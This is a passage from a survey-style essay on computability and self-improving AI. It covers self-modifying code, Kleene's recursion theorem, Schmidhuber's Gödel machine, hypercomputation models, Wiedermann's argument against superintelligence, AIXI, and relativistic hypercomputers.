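On the same page, Turing predicted that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He expected this to apply most strongly late in the machine's education. He contrasted it with ordinary computing, where people aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and manage it only with a struggle. He had already taught a simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but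 he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing held that a learning machine follows fixed rules throughout and that its teacher would not know what was happening inside it, and he saw no conflict between these claims. The second claim is about incomprehensibility in practice, since he does not claim that a teacher with enough time could never find out.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that people typically use self-modifying code to protect software from reverse engineering or to hide computer viruses from programs that look for them. These techniques make the code harder to follow without changing the underlying algorithm. The program still computes the same function, so at least this much incomprehensibility requires no extra computing power.

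### What stored-program machines can compute

Self-modification was once routine. In 1948, engineers at Manchester built a store reliable and large enough to hold a program along with its data. According to the University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers*, people immediately saw the benefit of a program that could alter itself as it ran. Programmers needed the technique because the hardware was primitive, and they rarely use it today.

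In 1964, the logicians Calvin Elgot and Abraham Robinson introduced a mathematical model of such computers in *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages*. They wanted to give programming languages a precise meaning. Their model stores the program in the same memory as the data, as in the example above.

Cook and Reckhow compared their own version with a machine whose program cannot change. To make up for this, the fixed-program machine has an instruction that looks up a register whose address is in another register. They proved that each machine can simulate the other, with running times that differ by at most a constant factor. The interpreter above is one half of the proof. For the other half, they replaced each instruction of the fixed program with a short sequence of stored-program instructions, some of which overwrite neighbouring instructions.

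They then showed that a Turing machine can simulate the fixed-program machine. It keeps a list on its tape of the address and contents of every register used so far, and makes a few passes along the list for each instruction. Suppose the original computation takes time T, where operations on longer numbers take longer. The list never gets longer than some constant multiple of T, so the simulation takes time on the order of T². If every operation is instead counted as taking the same time regardless of the size of the numbers, the bound rises to T³. Turing machines can therefore compute every function that these self-modifying machines can, and vice versa. Squaring the running time is a serious slowdown in practice, since it turns a million steps into a million million, but it comes from using a tape, and self-modification accounts for only a constant factor.

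By 1972, researchers took the result for granted. In *On Self-Modifying Programs*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1972) wrote that, of course, "no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions". He thought self-modification might still give programmers better ways to organise large intelligent systems.

### Programs that use their own text

A different worry is that an AI would need a complete description of itself before it could redesign itself. That description would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Kleene's recursion theorem, which dates from 1938, shows that there is no such regress. Let g be any computable rule that takes the text of a program and an input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

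e(x) = g(e, x).

On the right-hand side, e stands for the program's own text. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had a copy of itself to work with.

The proof needs one trick. If p is a program that takes two inputs, let s(p) be the program that results from fixing p's first input as p's own text, so that s(p)(x) = p(p, x). Producing s(p) from p is a mechanical job of pasting text. Now let q be the program that works out q(p, x) = g(s(p), x), and let e be s(q). Then

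e(x) = q(q, x) = g(s(q), x) = g(e, x).

The regress never starts because e does not contain a full copy of itself. It contains q and a method for reconstructing the rest.

Different choices of g give different kinds of self-reference. If g returns the text it receives, e prints itself. If g makes a specified improvement to that text, e prints an improved version of itself, which another program can then run. All of these are ordinary programs. Having its own text doesn't let a program predict everything it will do, because the halting problem is just as unsolvable for programs that can read themselves.

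### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The most ambitious design for a self-rewriting program comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. His program may rewrite any part of its own code, provided that it first proves the rewrite to be worthwhile. With details from his later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the design works like this:

1. A programmer supplies the initial software, which includes an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software itself, and whatever the programmer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future.
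2. The proof searcher systematically tries out programs whose outputs are proofs. It is looking for a pair consisting of a new program and a proof that using this program to rewrite the software will increase utility.
3. Once it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which rewrites the software. The rewrite may replace the problem solver, and it may even destroy the proof searcher.
4. The new software takes over. If it still includes a proof searcher, the search for further improvements can continue.

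An ordinary computer could carry out every part of this. Generating candidate proofs in order, checking each line of a proof against the axioms, and replacing one text with another are all mechanical. Schmidhuber specifies in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that the machine rewrites its code "in a computable way". The interpreter argument therefore applies to a Gödel machine just as it does to the program with five instructions.

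Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, because the proof has to show that continuing to search for a different rewrite would not be better. This optimality is relative to the axioms. He also claims that if no provably useful and optimal rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either". That is true of people who accept only what follows from the same axioms. But a person might try a change that works even though its success cannot be proved from the axioms, and software engineers make useful changes without proof every day. A brute-force search through possible programs is also computationally infeasible in Yampolskiy's view, whatever its theoretical merits.

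Nothing in the design keeps the later versions understandable. The machine could replace all of its original code several times. Each rewrite would come with a proof that it increases utility, but the proof might be extremely long and need not explain how the new version works. Someone who checked every line would know that the change was worth making but might know little else about it.

### Systems that do gain power

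Self-modification can extend what a system computes if the system starts out weaker than a Turing machine. Reiter studied flowcharts, which are diagrams of a program's steps and choices with no memory apart from the current position in the diagram. He first let a flowchart overwrite its own instructions while keeping its size fixed. This does not extend what flowcharts can compute, because such a flowchart has only finitely many possible versions, and a single larger flowchart can contain them all and jump from one to another.

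He then let the flowchart create new instructions without limit, and this does add power. His example tests a condition repeatedly. Each time the condition holds, the program adds another copy of an action A to itself, and when the condition fails, it performs all the copies in a row. If the condition held five times, the program does A six times. An ordinary flowchart cannot do this for every possible run, because it has nowhere to keep a count. The growing program uses its own length as memory for the count. A Turing machine would gain no power from the same ability, because its tape already gives it unlimited memory.

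The same thing happens with finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states and transitions between them. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is the state it is in, so no finite automaton can check whether the brackets balance in formulas of every length. *Self-Modifying Finite Automata* (Shutt 1995) investigates a model in which making a transition can also add new states and transitions. The automaton has a fixed number of registers, and according to Shutt's web page on the model, it can attach new transitions to a newly created state only while that state is in a register.

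Shutt proves that a self-modifying automaton with 2n + 1 registers can recognise whatever a Turing machine with n states can. The automaton builds a chain of transitions that represents the Turing machine's tape, with one transition for each square. As it moves along this chain, it builds another that represents the tape one step later. This construction sometimes leaves the automaton with several possible transitions, and it succeeds if any choice leads to acceptance. A more elaborate construction, with 2n + 6 registers and a marker at the end of the input, never leaves more than one. But when Shutt imposes a much stricter ban on ambiguity, self-modification adds no power, and the automata can recognise only what ordinary finite automata can.

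Self-modification can also make very limited instruction sets universal. Rojas (1996), in *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation*, shows that four elementary instructions are enough if a program can modify itself. None of them is a conditional jump, the usual way to make a program's next step depend on a test. A program can get the same effect by calculating an address from its data and writing that address into a later instruction. Morse (2018), in *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, describes code that can simulate a Turing machine even though every instruction only modifies other instructions. The interpreter argument applies to all of these systems, so none can compute more than a Turing machine can.

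Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also gain power when they can write to a memory. A transformer reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers to choose the next token. Each layer compares every token with every other, so if the transformer's internal numbers have a fixed length, one pass over n tokens takes work roughly proportional to n². The main theorem in Cook and Reckhow's paper implies that a computer can solve some problems in time proportional to n³ but not in time proportional to n². So no transformer of this kind can solve those problems in a single pass for inputs of every length.

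The limit disappears if the transformer can write tokens on a scratchpad and read them back on later passes. To simulate a Turing machine, it can write one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The last token gives the current state. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, and looks for the most recent step that wrote on that square. In 2021, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published a proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its internal numbers have unlimited precision. In 2025, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that numbers of a fixed size are enough, provided that the model can read enough text at once for the memory the computation needs.

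These theorems show that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training would find them. Any real model can read only a finite amount of text at once, so it is universal only in the loose sense that a laptop is. A transformer with a scratchpad cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot, because an ordinary program can do all of its arithmetic.

### How much information a closed program can add

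Another result concerns a closed program, one that receives no input after it starts and uses no random numbers. Its state after t steps depends only on the program it started as and on t. So the instruction "run this program for t steps" picks out the state exactly, and its length gives a bound:

shortest description of the state ≤ length of the original program + about log₂ t bits.

The logarithm appears because writing down a number t takes about log₂ t binary digits. A few extra bits encode the instruction and mark where the program ends and the number begins. Yudkowsky used this measure of complexity in *Complexity and Intelligence*.

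The second term is tiny. Suppose a closed program one megabyte long rewrites itself for a thousand years at a million billion steps a second. It takes about 3 × 10²⁵ steps, a number that fits in 85 bits, or less than eleven bytes. By then the program might fill a warehouse with disks, but one megabyte plus a handful of bytes would still be enough to describe their contents completely.

The bound would not apply in this form to most real AI systems, because they take in data and messages from outside, and a description of the system's state would have to include those too. Systems that take in outside input forever have no fixed limit of this kind.

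Even for a closed program, a short description does not make the state easy to understand. The only general way to find out what the description produces is to carry it out, which in the example takes all 3 × 10²⁵ steps. (Logical depth is a measure of how long this takes.) The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page or two, and a short program could in principle work out perfect play from every position by trying all the possible continuations. By the measure used in the bound, a complete table of perfect play therefore contains hardly more information than the rules. Yet people have known the rules for centuries, and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

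## Theoretical models in which a learning system exceeds a Turing machine

A program cannot exceed a Turing machine by rewriting itself, as the interpreter argument shows. But an AI might also learn forever, take in whatever input its environment provides, or run on hardware that stores numbers with infinitely many digits. Theorists have built a mathematical model of each possibility and proved that each model can do things no Turing machine can. These proofs are the strongest formal case against premise 1. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but there is disagreement about where the extra power comes from.

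### Answers that may always change

In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each asked what a machine could do if it never had to signal that it had finished. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam allowed a procedure to "change its mind" any finite number of times. Gold considered a machine that guesses endlessly, and counted a problem as solved "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is the same and correct.

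Under this rule, a machine can solve the halting problem. It follows the same routine as Copeland's accelerating machine: it writes "no", simulates the program in question, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program halts. In symbols, let φ(P, k) be 1 if program P halts within k steps and 0 if it does not. Anyone can compute φ by running P for k steps, and the halting function is its limit:

halting(P) = lim φ(P, k) as k → ∞.

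The machine's last answer is correct for every program, and it changes its answer at most once, but nobody can tell which answer is the last. For a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the machine would be showing "no" today. That answer is final if the conjecture is true, but the machine would also be showing "no" if the first counterexample were still a trillion steps away. No general method can recognise a final answer, because anyone who had one could wait for the final answer and so solve the halting problem in the ordinary sense.

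Unlike Copeland's machine, Putnam's never completes the infinite series of steps, so an ordinary laptop could start running it. Putnam and Gold added only a more generous definition of success. Burgin (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, argues that limit machines refuted the thesis as soon as they appeared in 1965. His argument works only if "algorithm" includes methods whose user never learns when the result has arrived, but the clerk in Turing's paper was supposed to end up with a result he could use.

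The model describes something real about learning, since a scientist or an AI might settle on the truth about some question without ever being able to prove that the matter is closed. *Hypercomputation* (2012) also links such machines to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's view that intelligence consists of trial and error. But in Ashby's own example, trial and error saves an enormous amount of time without computing anything new. Someone wants a thousand spinning wheels all to show the letter A. Spinning them all together until every wheel shows A would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, while keeping each A and respinning only the rest takes seconds. An AI that revises its beliefs for ever is likewise running an ordinary program at every moment, and an interpreter can reproduce each of its revisions.

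### Interaction and advice

A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts. A web service or a chatbot gets its input a piece at a time, and what a user types next may depend on the last reply. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in the 1990s that this makes interaction more powerful than algorithms. According to *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), he reasoned that the possible input streams are infinite sequences, and no numbered list can contain them all. In a 2005 paper quoted in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, Wegner and Dina Goldin wrote that applications such as operating systems and intelligent agents "cannot be modeled by Turing machines".

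One program can handle any infinite input stream, even though there are more such streams than Turing machines, because at any moment it has received only a finite part of the stream. Suppose a system reads messages one at a time and must reject any message that follows one it accepted. A Turing machine that starts afresh with each message can't do this, because it has no record of its last decision, but one that receives a transcript of the whole conversation can. Interaction therefore adds memory between messages, and it allows a machine to produce something uncomputable only if the stream from outside is itself uncomputable. Given such a stream, even a program that copies its input to its output would produce an uncomputable sequence.

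The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann formalized this outside help by adding "advice" to an interactive Turing machine. Advice is an extra string of symbols that can depend on the length of the input but not on its contents. It does not have to be something a program could produce.

A small amount of advice is enough to solve the halting problem. For programs n symbols long, let the advice be the text of the one that runs longest before halting. To find out whether another program P of length n halts, the machine runs P and this slowest program side by side. If the slowest program finishes while P is still running, P will never halt. The machine's instructions are short, and the advice is no longer than P.

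No Turing machine can generate these strings for every n, because it could then solve the halting problem unaided. Only the infinite sequence of strings is uncomputable, since the string for any one length is finite and could be written into an ordinary program.

In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue that a trained model that no longer changes is equivalent to a finite-state transducer (a finite automaton that also writes output), because its memory is fixed. They conclude that no single model is strictly Turing-complete, any more than a laptop is. They also consider a "lineage", an endless sequence of models in which each model replaces the previous one and inherits what it learned. They sketch a proof that lineages have exactly the power of interactive Turing machines with advice, where the advice for each stage is a full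 description of the model in use at that stage.

They call this power "super-Turing", but say they mean only that interactive Turing machines without advice cannot simulate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. The caution is sensible. Their theorem does imply that some lineage exists whose models contain the right halting advice, but an engineer would already need that advice to build it.

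Of these models, a lineage is the closest to an AI that keeps replacing itself. If each model designs the next without outside help, the first model determines the whole sequence, so an interpreter can generate it and a Turing machine can work out all the "advice" for itself. A lineage exceeds a Turing machine only if something uncomputable enters from outside, through the data, the designers or chance. Fair coin tosses would almost certainly make the sequence of models uncomputable, but they would not guide it towards the correct answers to any particular uncomputable problem.

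### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied a neural network whose power depends on what kind of numbers it uses. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, sets out the results. The network has a fixed, finite number of neurons, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each neuron takes a new value:

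xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here the x's are the neurons' current values, the u's are the inputs, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The recurrent neural networks that Siegelmann and Sontag studied can compute exactly what Turing machines can if all their weights are rational numbers (fractions), and 886 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, the same design can compute more, because one weight can store infinitely many answers.

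To see how, number all the programs and write a weight in base 4, with the digit 3 in place n if program n halts and the digit 1 if it does not. If program 1 halts, program 2 runs for ever and program 3 halts, the weight begins 0.313. Starting with x equal to the weight, the network can read off one answer after another with two calculations of the kind its neurons perform:

answer = σ(4x − 2), next x = 4x − 1 − 2 × answer.

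Cut off after three digits, the weight is 55/64, or 0.859375, and the calculation goes like this:

| Program | x | Answer | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.859375 | 1 (halts) | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0 (runs for ever) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 (halts) | 0 |

The weight's digits would together contain the entire halting function, so no program could generate them all. An irrational weight is not enough by itself. π is irrational, but a program can generate its digits, so a Turing machine can simulate a network that has π as a weight.

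The weight does the same job as advice. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), real-weight networks compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Computer scientists call this class P/poly. It includes some but not all uncomputable problems.

Siegelmann also reports that "linear precision suffices", meaning that only a number of digits of each weight proportional to q can affect the first q steps of a run. She presents this as a form of robustness, since small errors in the weights don't matter for a while. It also means that, for a run of any given length, truncating every weight to a rational number would give the same output. A real-weight network can therefore do more than a rational-weight network only over an unlimited collection of ever longer runs.

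In a variant of the model, all the weights are fractions, but the network has a coin that comes up heads with probability p, where p may be uncomputable. No neuron has direct access to p, but the network can estimate it by counting heads, which still gives it some power beyond a Turing machine. The gain is smaller because halving the error in the estimate takes about four times as many tosses, so the network obtains the digits of p slowly. Siegelmann notes that some kinds of continuous noise instead reduce the network's power below that of ordinary finite automata.

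### Davis's objection

Martin Davis thought it misleading to describe this as going beyond the Turing limit. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he wrote that the weights are in effect inputs, whatever Siegelmann calls them, so that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". He later argued against the whole field in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004).

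The computer scientist José Félix Costa, whom Davis was answering, had pointed out that the network's official inputs are finite and ordinary. He saw the achievement as identifying precisely what such networks compute in polynomial time, and he did not claim that anyone could build one. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't answer Davis's point about the source of the power. A finite computation that starts from computable numbers and applies computable operations ends with computable numbers, so a model that yields uncomputable answers in finite time must have something uncomputable among its ingredients.

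Siegelmann answers that nature may supply the uncomputable weights. Just as the planets move according to the exact value of the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure it, a physical network would run on the exact values of its weights. She adds that nobody has to set the weights in advance. Since the first q steps depend only on the early digits, a network could learn further digits while it computes. But this doesn't explain where the uncomputable digits come from. A computable learning method applied to computable data will yield computable digits, so for learning to help, the world the network learns from must already contain the uncomputable number.

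A contributor to *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006), an online discussion among philosophers, made a different complaint, that refusing to allow uncomputable inputs rules out hypercomputation by definition and teaches us nothing about the world. This seems right. Davis did not prove that nature contains no such inputs, and whether it does is a question for physics. But Premise 1 of the universality argument is threatened only if an AI can obtain such an input.

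Davis also argued in *Why There Is No Such Discipline as Hypercomputation* that no finite amount of data can show that a sequence is uncomputable, because any finite string of digits is the beginning of some computable sequence. Someone who owned a working real-weight network could therefore never show from its output alone that it was one.

### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

In *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012), Wiedermann used advice to argue that machines will never surpass human intelligence in kind. His argument is probably the closest in the technical literature to the universality argument, although it starts from the opposite assumption, that Turing machines are too weak to model minds.

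Wiedermann defines a cognitive system as anything that collects, stores and uses information, including a person equipped with instruments, such as an astronomer with the Hubble telescope. Such systems interact with their surroundings, evolve over generations, and have no fixed stopping time. At any stage a cognitive system is finite. Wiedermann cites a physical estimate that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space can hold at most about 10³¹ bits, so he models each stage as a finite-state transducer. He models evolution as an infinite sequence of transducers, each of which keeps some of its predecessor's states, together with a schedule for switching from one to the next. Neither the sequence nor the schedule has to be computable. He and van Leeuwen had already proved that these "evolving automata" have the same power as interactive Turing machines with advice, and he concludes that cognitive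 systems may have super-Turing power.

More advice allows a machine to solve more problems. Wiedermann uses this to derive infinitely many hierarchies of cognitive systems, each with infinitely many levels, where systems at each level can solve problems that systems at lower levels cannot. He places human intelligence somewhere in these hierarchies, with infinitely many levels above it, so this part of the argument seems to favour superintelligence.

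He then tries to say how high the human level is, using the arithmetical hierarchy. Logicians use this to rank problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" they need in order to state them, on top of a test that a computer can carry out. The halting problem needs only one such phrase: there is a number k such that P halts within k steps. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₁. A problem belongs to the next class, Σ₂, if the answer for n is yes exactly when

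there is an a such that, for every b, S(n, a, b),

where S is a computable test. An example is whether a machine will print only finitely many digits. The answer is yes if there is a step a such that the machine prints nothing at any later step b. This is the reverse of the question in Turing's 1936 paper, which is harder than the halting problem. Putnam's machines solve the problems for which both the yes cases and the no cases have the Σ₂ form. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) showed that taking limits of limits, and so on, leads to the higher levels.

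Wiedermann proposes that the power of human-level intelligence does not go above Σ₂. His case rests partly on similar estimates by Roger Penrose and several other thinkers, and partly on the red-green Turing machine, a model he designed with van Leeuwen. This is an ordinary Turing machine, except that it never halts and each of its states is either red or green. It accepts an input if, from some moment on, it stays in green states for ever. That condition has the form of a Σ₂ statement, and these machines recognise exactly the Σ₂ problems. Wiedermann compares the changes of colour to a person wavering between yes and no over a hard question.

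The resemblance is weak evidence, and he calls the proposal a thesis, not a theorem. People waver, but a chess program also revises its choice of best move as it searches further. Like Putnam's machine, the red-green machine gets its extra power because an answer counts as given even though nobody can tell when it is final.

Wiedermann finally argues that no foreseeable growth in computing power will carry machines to the interesting levels above us. He uses the busy beaver problem, which asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. One machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Wiedermann wrote, researchers knew of a six-state machine that runs for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps. For ten states, the number is larger than a tower of exponents of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. No computable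 function keeps up with this sequence, because anyone who had such a function could solve the halting problem by running each machine for the number of steps the function gives. So even if computing power doubled every year forever, it would not catch up with the sequence.

The busy beaver example doesn't support a ceiling at the human level, although its mathematics is right. A machine with a halting oracle could compute the busy beaver numbers, so the problem falls within the Σ₂ bound. The example therefore shows that brute force cannot solve everything in the class that Wiedermann uses to bound human intelligence, but he doesn't claim that people can solve all of it either. The Σ₂ bound also includes every problem that any computer could solve, and, as Yampolskiy replied to Walsh, those are enough for superintelligence.

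Wiedermann's paper also uses "superintelligence" in an unusual sense, to mean the ability to solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good required only a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Good's definition to ordinary Turing machines and, drawing on Bostrom, describes a superintelligent one as almost surely possible. Wiedermann expects future systems to solve the same problems that humans can solve, only "substantially faster and more reliably". Good might have called such a system superintelligent, and Bostrom would presumably call it at least a speed superintelligence. Wiedermann does not discuss whether people could understand how it worked.

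### AIXI

AIXI, a well-known model of an ideal mind, is uncomputable. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it knows nothing about. AIXI extends Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction to an agent that acts. It considers an infinite class of possible environments, including every one that a program could simulate, and gives each a starting weight. It updates these weights based on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments.

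Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can do this exactly. The proof resembles Hall's example of the predictor that a second program defeats by reversing its answers:

1. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then another program could simulate AIXI and serve as its environment. Let this environment pay no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else.
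2. AIXI learns to predict what happens to it. Since it keeps getting nothing, the reward it expects from its own behaviour sinks towards 0.
3. The hostile environment is one of those that AIXI considers, so it had some positive starting weight w. Doing something different would therefore have an expected reward of at least w.
4. Eventually the expected reward from AIXI's own behaviour drops below w. At that point AIXI is not taking the best action, which contradicts its definition.

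AIXI is uncomputable, and in its standard form it is not even computable in the limit, so no ordinary program could converge on its choices by revising its answers indefinitely. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. Leike and Hutter show that a Putnam-style machine can compute the agent's actions if the agent may fall short of the best value by a small fixed amount and the definition of value is slightly changed. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be computable in the limit, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

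Programmers have written working systems inspired by AIXI. All of them run on digital computers, so everything they do is computable. The perfect agent needs hypercomputation, but an agent much better than any human might not.

AIXI also separates being computable from being understandable, two properties that the universality argument ties together. It computes something no Turing machine can, yet its definition takes only a few lines of mathematics, and people have proved a good deal about how it would behave. A billion-instruction program that rewrote itself on an ordinary computer could be much harder to understand.

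## Whether physics or the human mind goes beyond Turing machines

According to premise 4 of the universality argument, the Church–Turing thesis makes the idea of computing something that no Turing machine can incoherent, meaning that it contains a contradiction, as the idea of a four-sided triangle does. Nobody has found such a contradiction, and the most obvious way of looking for one fails.

### Why logic does not rule out hypercomputers

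The proof that no program solves the halting problem does not show that no device can. Suppose a device D correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. An engineer could build D into a machine that behaves like Q, the self-defeating program in that proof. Giving this machine its own code would not produce a contradiction, because D only has to be right about ordinary programs, and a machine containing D is not one. Applied to D, the proof shows only that D cannot solve the halting problem for machines that contain D.

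In 2003, Paolo Cotogno tried to prove that physical hypercomputers are impossible, using a similar self-referential argument. Müller thinks that other writers successfully rebutted Cotogno, and he sees little hope of proving hypercomputation contradictory. This concession is significant because Müller himself argues that accelerating machines are impossible in the actual world.

In *Hypercomputation*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the debate over hypercomputers to the history of geometry. In 1817, Carl Friedrich Gauss became convinced that one of Euclid's axioms did not follow from the others, but he was too worried about other mathematicians' reactions to publish. The geometries that drop this axiom seemed fanciful until Einstein used one to describe gravity. Ord complains that people have rarely accepted a claim about the universe as important as the impossibility of hypercomputers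 on such weak evidence. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out hypercomputers by intuition, but it gives no reason to expect that physicists will find one.

Deutsch, who supports the physical Church–Turing thesis, agrees that mathematics cannot settle the matter. In a 2004 passage that Müller quotes, he writes that computable functions have no special status within mathematics and are special only because of the laws of physics. He holds that different laws would have made different functions computable.

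### The evidence for the physical thesis

The logician Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, gave the first careful argument about machines in general in 1980. He considered machines that work in separate steps, and proposed four conditions:

- at each step, the machine's state has a finite description in terms of parts, which may be made of smaller parts;
- there is a fixed limit on how many levels of parts within parts the machine has;
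- a builder could assemble any state of the machine from a fixed, finite range of types of component;
- what happens to each part at the next step depends only on a limited region around it.

Gandy based the last condition on physics. If components have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed, only a limited portion of the machine can affect a given part in one step. He proved that a machine that meets all four conditions can compute only what a Turing machine can, even if a vast number of its parts work at once. He also showed that weakening the conditions in almost any way would allow machines that compute any function. For example, if a machine could react in one step to an arbitrarily large arrangement of parts, its designer could specify the right reaction to each arrangement.

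Gandy's theorem covers only machines of a certain kind, deliberately excluding analogue devices, and it leaves open whether nature contains other kinds. Deutsch's 1985 principle is bolder. He proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system by finite means, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that computers will ever equal human intelligence, object that the principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem. They are right, and the main evidence for the principle is inductive. Programs can approximate the laws that physicists have tested, and no experiment has revealed a process that needs an uncomputable law.

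Quantum computers are consistent with this evidence. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and describing the joint state of n qubits takes about 2ⁿ numbers. An ordinary computer with enough memory can store these numbers to any required accuracy, update them at each step, and in principle calculate the probability of every result. Quantum computers therefore compute the same functions as Turing machines. The simulation soon becomes far too slow to be practical, since 50 qubits need about a million billion numbers and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers can also solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than any known method for ordinary computers.

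*Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) points out that a world could obey exact laws and still be uncomputable. For example, a star could flash in the nth second of its life if and only if the nth program halts. Its history would be fixed in advance, but no program could predict for every second whether it would flash. The physical thesis therefore requires the laws of nature to be computable as well as exact.

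The opposite mistake is to infer hypercomputation from the existence of questions that no program can answer. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) criticises a recent argument that undecidable questions in physics show that no algorithm could simulate the universe. That conclusion would follow only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, but anyone can work out the next generation by hand. The paper is less convincing when it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable, because this assumes the physical version of the thesis, which is the point in dispute.

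### A computer in orbit around a black hole

The best-known proposal for a physical hypercomputer uses general relativity, in which clocks on different paths can measure very different times. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, contain a path on which a clock would tick forever. Signals from any point on that path can reach a single event, and a traveller can arrive at that event after a finite time by her own watch.

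Gábor Etesi and István Németi describe how to use one in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. Their setting is a slowly rotating black hole. With details from *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009), the plan is this:

1. An observer programs an ordinary computer to run some program P, to send her a signal if P halts, and otherwise to stay silent. She leaves the computer in a stable circular orbit around the black hole.
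2. She falls through the outer horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, and heads for a second horizon further in.
3. As she falls, she can receive signals from later and later in the computer's future. The whole of its infinite future fits into her finite journey.
4. If P ever halts, the signal reaches her by the time she gets to the inner horizon. If she gets there without a signal, P runs for ever.

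The computer never speeds up by its own clock, so it doesn't need the ever-faster parts of Copeland's accelerating machine. Instead, the shape of spacetime gives the computer unlimited time to run while only a finite time passes for the observer. Etesi and Németi note that the observer could also learn whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, by having the computer search for a contradiction. But she could not tell anyone outside, because she cannot get back through the outer horizon.

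Physicists have raised several objections, including that an observer who fell into a black hole with no rotation or charge would be torn apart, because its gravity would pull harder on the nearer parts of her body than on the rest. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) gives the reply that this stretching is negligible in a slowly rotating black hole, whose singularity is a ring that she can avoid. The survey also mentions other spacetimes in which the computer might fall in while the observer stays outside.

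A second problem is the signal. The black hole compresses an infinite stretch of the computer's time into a finite stretch of the observer's, so it also compresses any light that reaches her. Light sent later arrives with more energy, without any upper limit, and the same is true of stray light from the rest of the universe. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) puts a number on this kind of difficulty. Let α be the factor by which the computer's running time exceeds the observer's, and let E be the highest energy that both can survive. In flat spacetime and many other realistic ones, the result amounts to

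log α ≤ constant × E × the observer's time,

where the logarithm is the natural one and the units are those in which energy multiplied by time is a pure number. This permits an enormous speed-up, because α can grow exponentially. But α is finite whenever E and the time are finite, and a finite speed-up adds no computable functions.

Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis may rule out the plan. Its strong form is roughly that in any realistic spacetime, the state of the world at one time determines everything that happens later. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) notes that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes break this rule. The hypothesis remains unproved in general, so it is an expectation about nature and doesn't refute the plan. The computer would also need unlimited energy and memory, and most physicists expect every black hole to evaporate eventually.

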